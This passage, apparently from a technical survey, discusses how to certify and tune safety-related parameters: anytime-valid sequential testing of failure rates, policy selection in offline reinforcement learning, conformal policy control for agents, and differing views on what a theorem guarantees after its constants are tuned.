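There is a valid way to keep checking the results as trials come in. Farzaneh and Simeone describe tests that start with a score of 1 and multiply it after each trial by

1 − μ · (loss − α),

where μ is a number chosen before the trial. If the true failure rate is above α, the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, which also underlies the Bayesian harm bounds, it then has at most a probability of δ of ever reaching 1/δ. With α = 1% and μ = 0.5, a success multiplies the score by 1.005 and a failure multiplies it by 0.505. The setting passes at 95% confidence after 601 successes in a row, and each failure costs about 137 additional successes. Developers can stop whenever they like, but they have to start again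 if they change the system.

Finally, trials on a real system can cause harm. If 100 settings fail 1% of the time on average, testing each 1,000 times causes about 1,000 failures. The chatbot filter avoids this because the developer can apply every threshold to the same recorded requests. A patient's record, however, shows only the response to the treatment the patient received.

### Offline reinforcement learning

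Offline reinforcement learning has this problem because the learner has only a log of past behavior. An estimation error can make an action that is rare in the log look excellent, and the learner cannot try the action to check. Many algorithms are therefore pessimistic and penalize departures from the logged behavior. The learner still chooses actions it has overestimated if the penalty is too small, but a penalty that is too large makes it merely copy the log.

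Researchers often choose the size of this penalty by running the resulting policies in the real environment. In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues write that most papers in the field report results for the best settings found this way, which they call "against the spirit" of offline learning. Papers often don't report the number of these runs. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites work by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, who studied how results depend on that number and concluded that plain imitation of the logged behavior outperformed all the baselines.

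To choose a policy from the log alone, a developer has to estimate how well each one would do without running it. Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, choosing the best policy is as hard as this estimation. Suppose a method could choose between two policies using little data. To evaluate a policy with it, one could add a first step to the environment, where one option is to stop and collect a known reward r, and the other is to continue with the policy being evaluated. The method's choice shows whether that policy is worth more than r. Ten such comparisons, with r set each time to halve the remaining range, determine the policy's value to within a thousandth of the original range.

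Estimation can require enormous amounts of data, and so can selection. For A actions, H steps and an error of ε, some problems require on the order of

A^(H−1) / ε²

logged episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. With four actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, that is about 26 million. Selection becomes much easier if the log covers everything that the candidate policies do and the function class is suitable. But these are again assumptions about coverage and membership.

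Experiments have had mixed results. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that logged data can rank policies reliably, even in difficult tasks with image inputs, if researchers carefully choose the learning algorithm and the method of estimating values. One method it found effective was fitted Q evaluation, which learns a value function for each policy from the log. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) objects that such estimators bring "yet another set of hyperparameters" to choose. When Liu and colleagues used fitted Q evaluation on 90 policies for two Atari games, its estimates were little use for ranking them.

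They propose selecting policies by their Bellman errors, the step-to-step inconsistencies that GOLF also tests, because developers can tune this method by ordinary cross-validation on the log. The method used data more efficiently than others based on Bellman errors, but its theory requires stronger conditions than value estimation does.

The penalty for leaving the logged behavior is the hardest setting to choose. According to *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it "cannot realistically be tuned" offline, because tuning it would require knowing where the evaluation method stops being trustworthy. The paper's method instead lets users adjust it while the system is running.

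### Certified tuning for agents

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use logged data to decide how far an agent may depart from a safe policy. They assume that the agent can calculate the probability of each action under both the safe policy and a new, more ambitious one. The agent then follows a mixture whose probabilities are proportional to

min( new policy's probability, β · safe policy's probability ).

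If the safe policy takes an action 1% of the time and the new one takes it 50% of the time, β = 5 caps the action's probability at 5% before rescaling. To choose β, the algorithm starts with a very small value, which gives the safe policy, and increases it step by step. At each step it estimates the failure rate, giving more weight to logged actions that the mixture would take more often, and adds a worst-case allowance for the next action. It stops before this total exceeds the limit α.

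For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss is then at most

α + max(α, 1 − α) · ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes when one data point is replaced. With α = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.24. An earlier theorem in the same paper, for settings that act on the loss directly, also needs a Lipschitz constant for the loss, which is a property of the unknown environment. Here the corresponding smoothness condition concerns only the agent's own policy, and the cap β ensures that it holds.

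This removes one unknown constant, but ε remains in the bound. Computing the exact weights takes too much computation, so the experiments use approximations that the theorem does not cover. The guarantee holds on average, assumes that the situations the agent meets stay similar, and requires a starting policy whose risk is already within the limit.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a test problem modeled on biological design. Over 80% of its proposals eventually broke the constraints without control, while control kept the rate near the chosen limit. Some controlled versions also found slightly better sequences because they wasted fewer trials. But those versions used limits above 60%, far too high if a violation did serious harm.

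### Three views of a tuned theorem

Researchers disagree about what the original theorem still guarantees once someone has tuned its constant. One view is that the guarantee is void. Fiedler and colleagues hold this view of SafeOpt, and Zhang and colleagues likewise write that existing methods "cannot provide any formal safety guarantees" when their assumptions fail. The argument is that a theorem beginning "if the norm is at most B" guarantees nothing about a machine whose norm nobody has bounded, and tuning picks a B that gives good results, which may not be large enough to bound the norm.

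Tuning may even favor values that are too small, since caution usually lowers performance. The small penalties that worked best in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulators suggest this. However, the objection applies only to input constants, because nobody has to tune a bound-only constant such as coverability.

On another view, the theorem is still a reason to prefer one form of algorithm over another. Huang and colleagues argue this for InferenceTimePessimism, which has the optimal guarantee for some value of β, whereas best-of-N may not have it for any N. A developer who tunes β is therefore searching a family that contains a good solution. Laidlaw and colleagues make a similar case for penalizing χ² instead of KL.

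The practical evidence for this view is weaker than the theory. The tests against well-tuned best-of-N showed that a worst-case advantage may not matter on ordinary problems. Even when the preferred form is better, the developer cannot infer from this how often the tuned system will fail.

Buhl and colleagues' safety case for debate treats the theorem as one premise in a wider safety argument. The best argument for this is that a proof rarely covers a whole system, but it does show what the remaining evidence must establish. For instance, an engineer who uses LoSBO knows that evidence is needed about the maximum slope and the noise limit. A certificate from held-out data can be another premise, for the conditions that the trials covered.

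Such an argument is no stronger than the evidence for the constant. Suppose reviewers think there is a 5% chance that an engineer's slope limit is too low, and the theorem has a failure probability δ of 1%. The total risk is then at most about 6%. Reducing δ to one in a million lowers this bound only to about 5%, so lowering it further requires better evidence about the slope. If that evidence comes from the same simulator as the test results, a single flaw in the simulator can undermine both.
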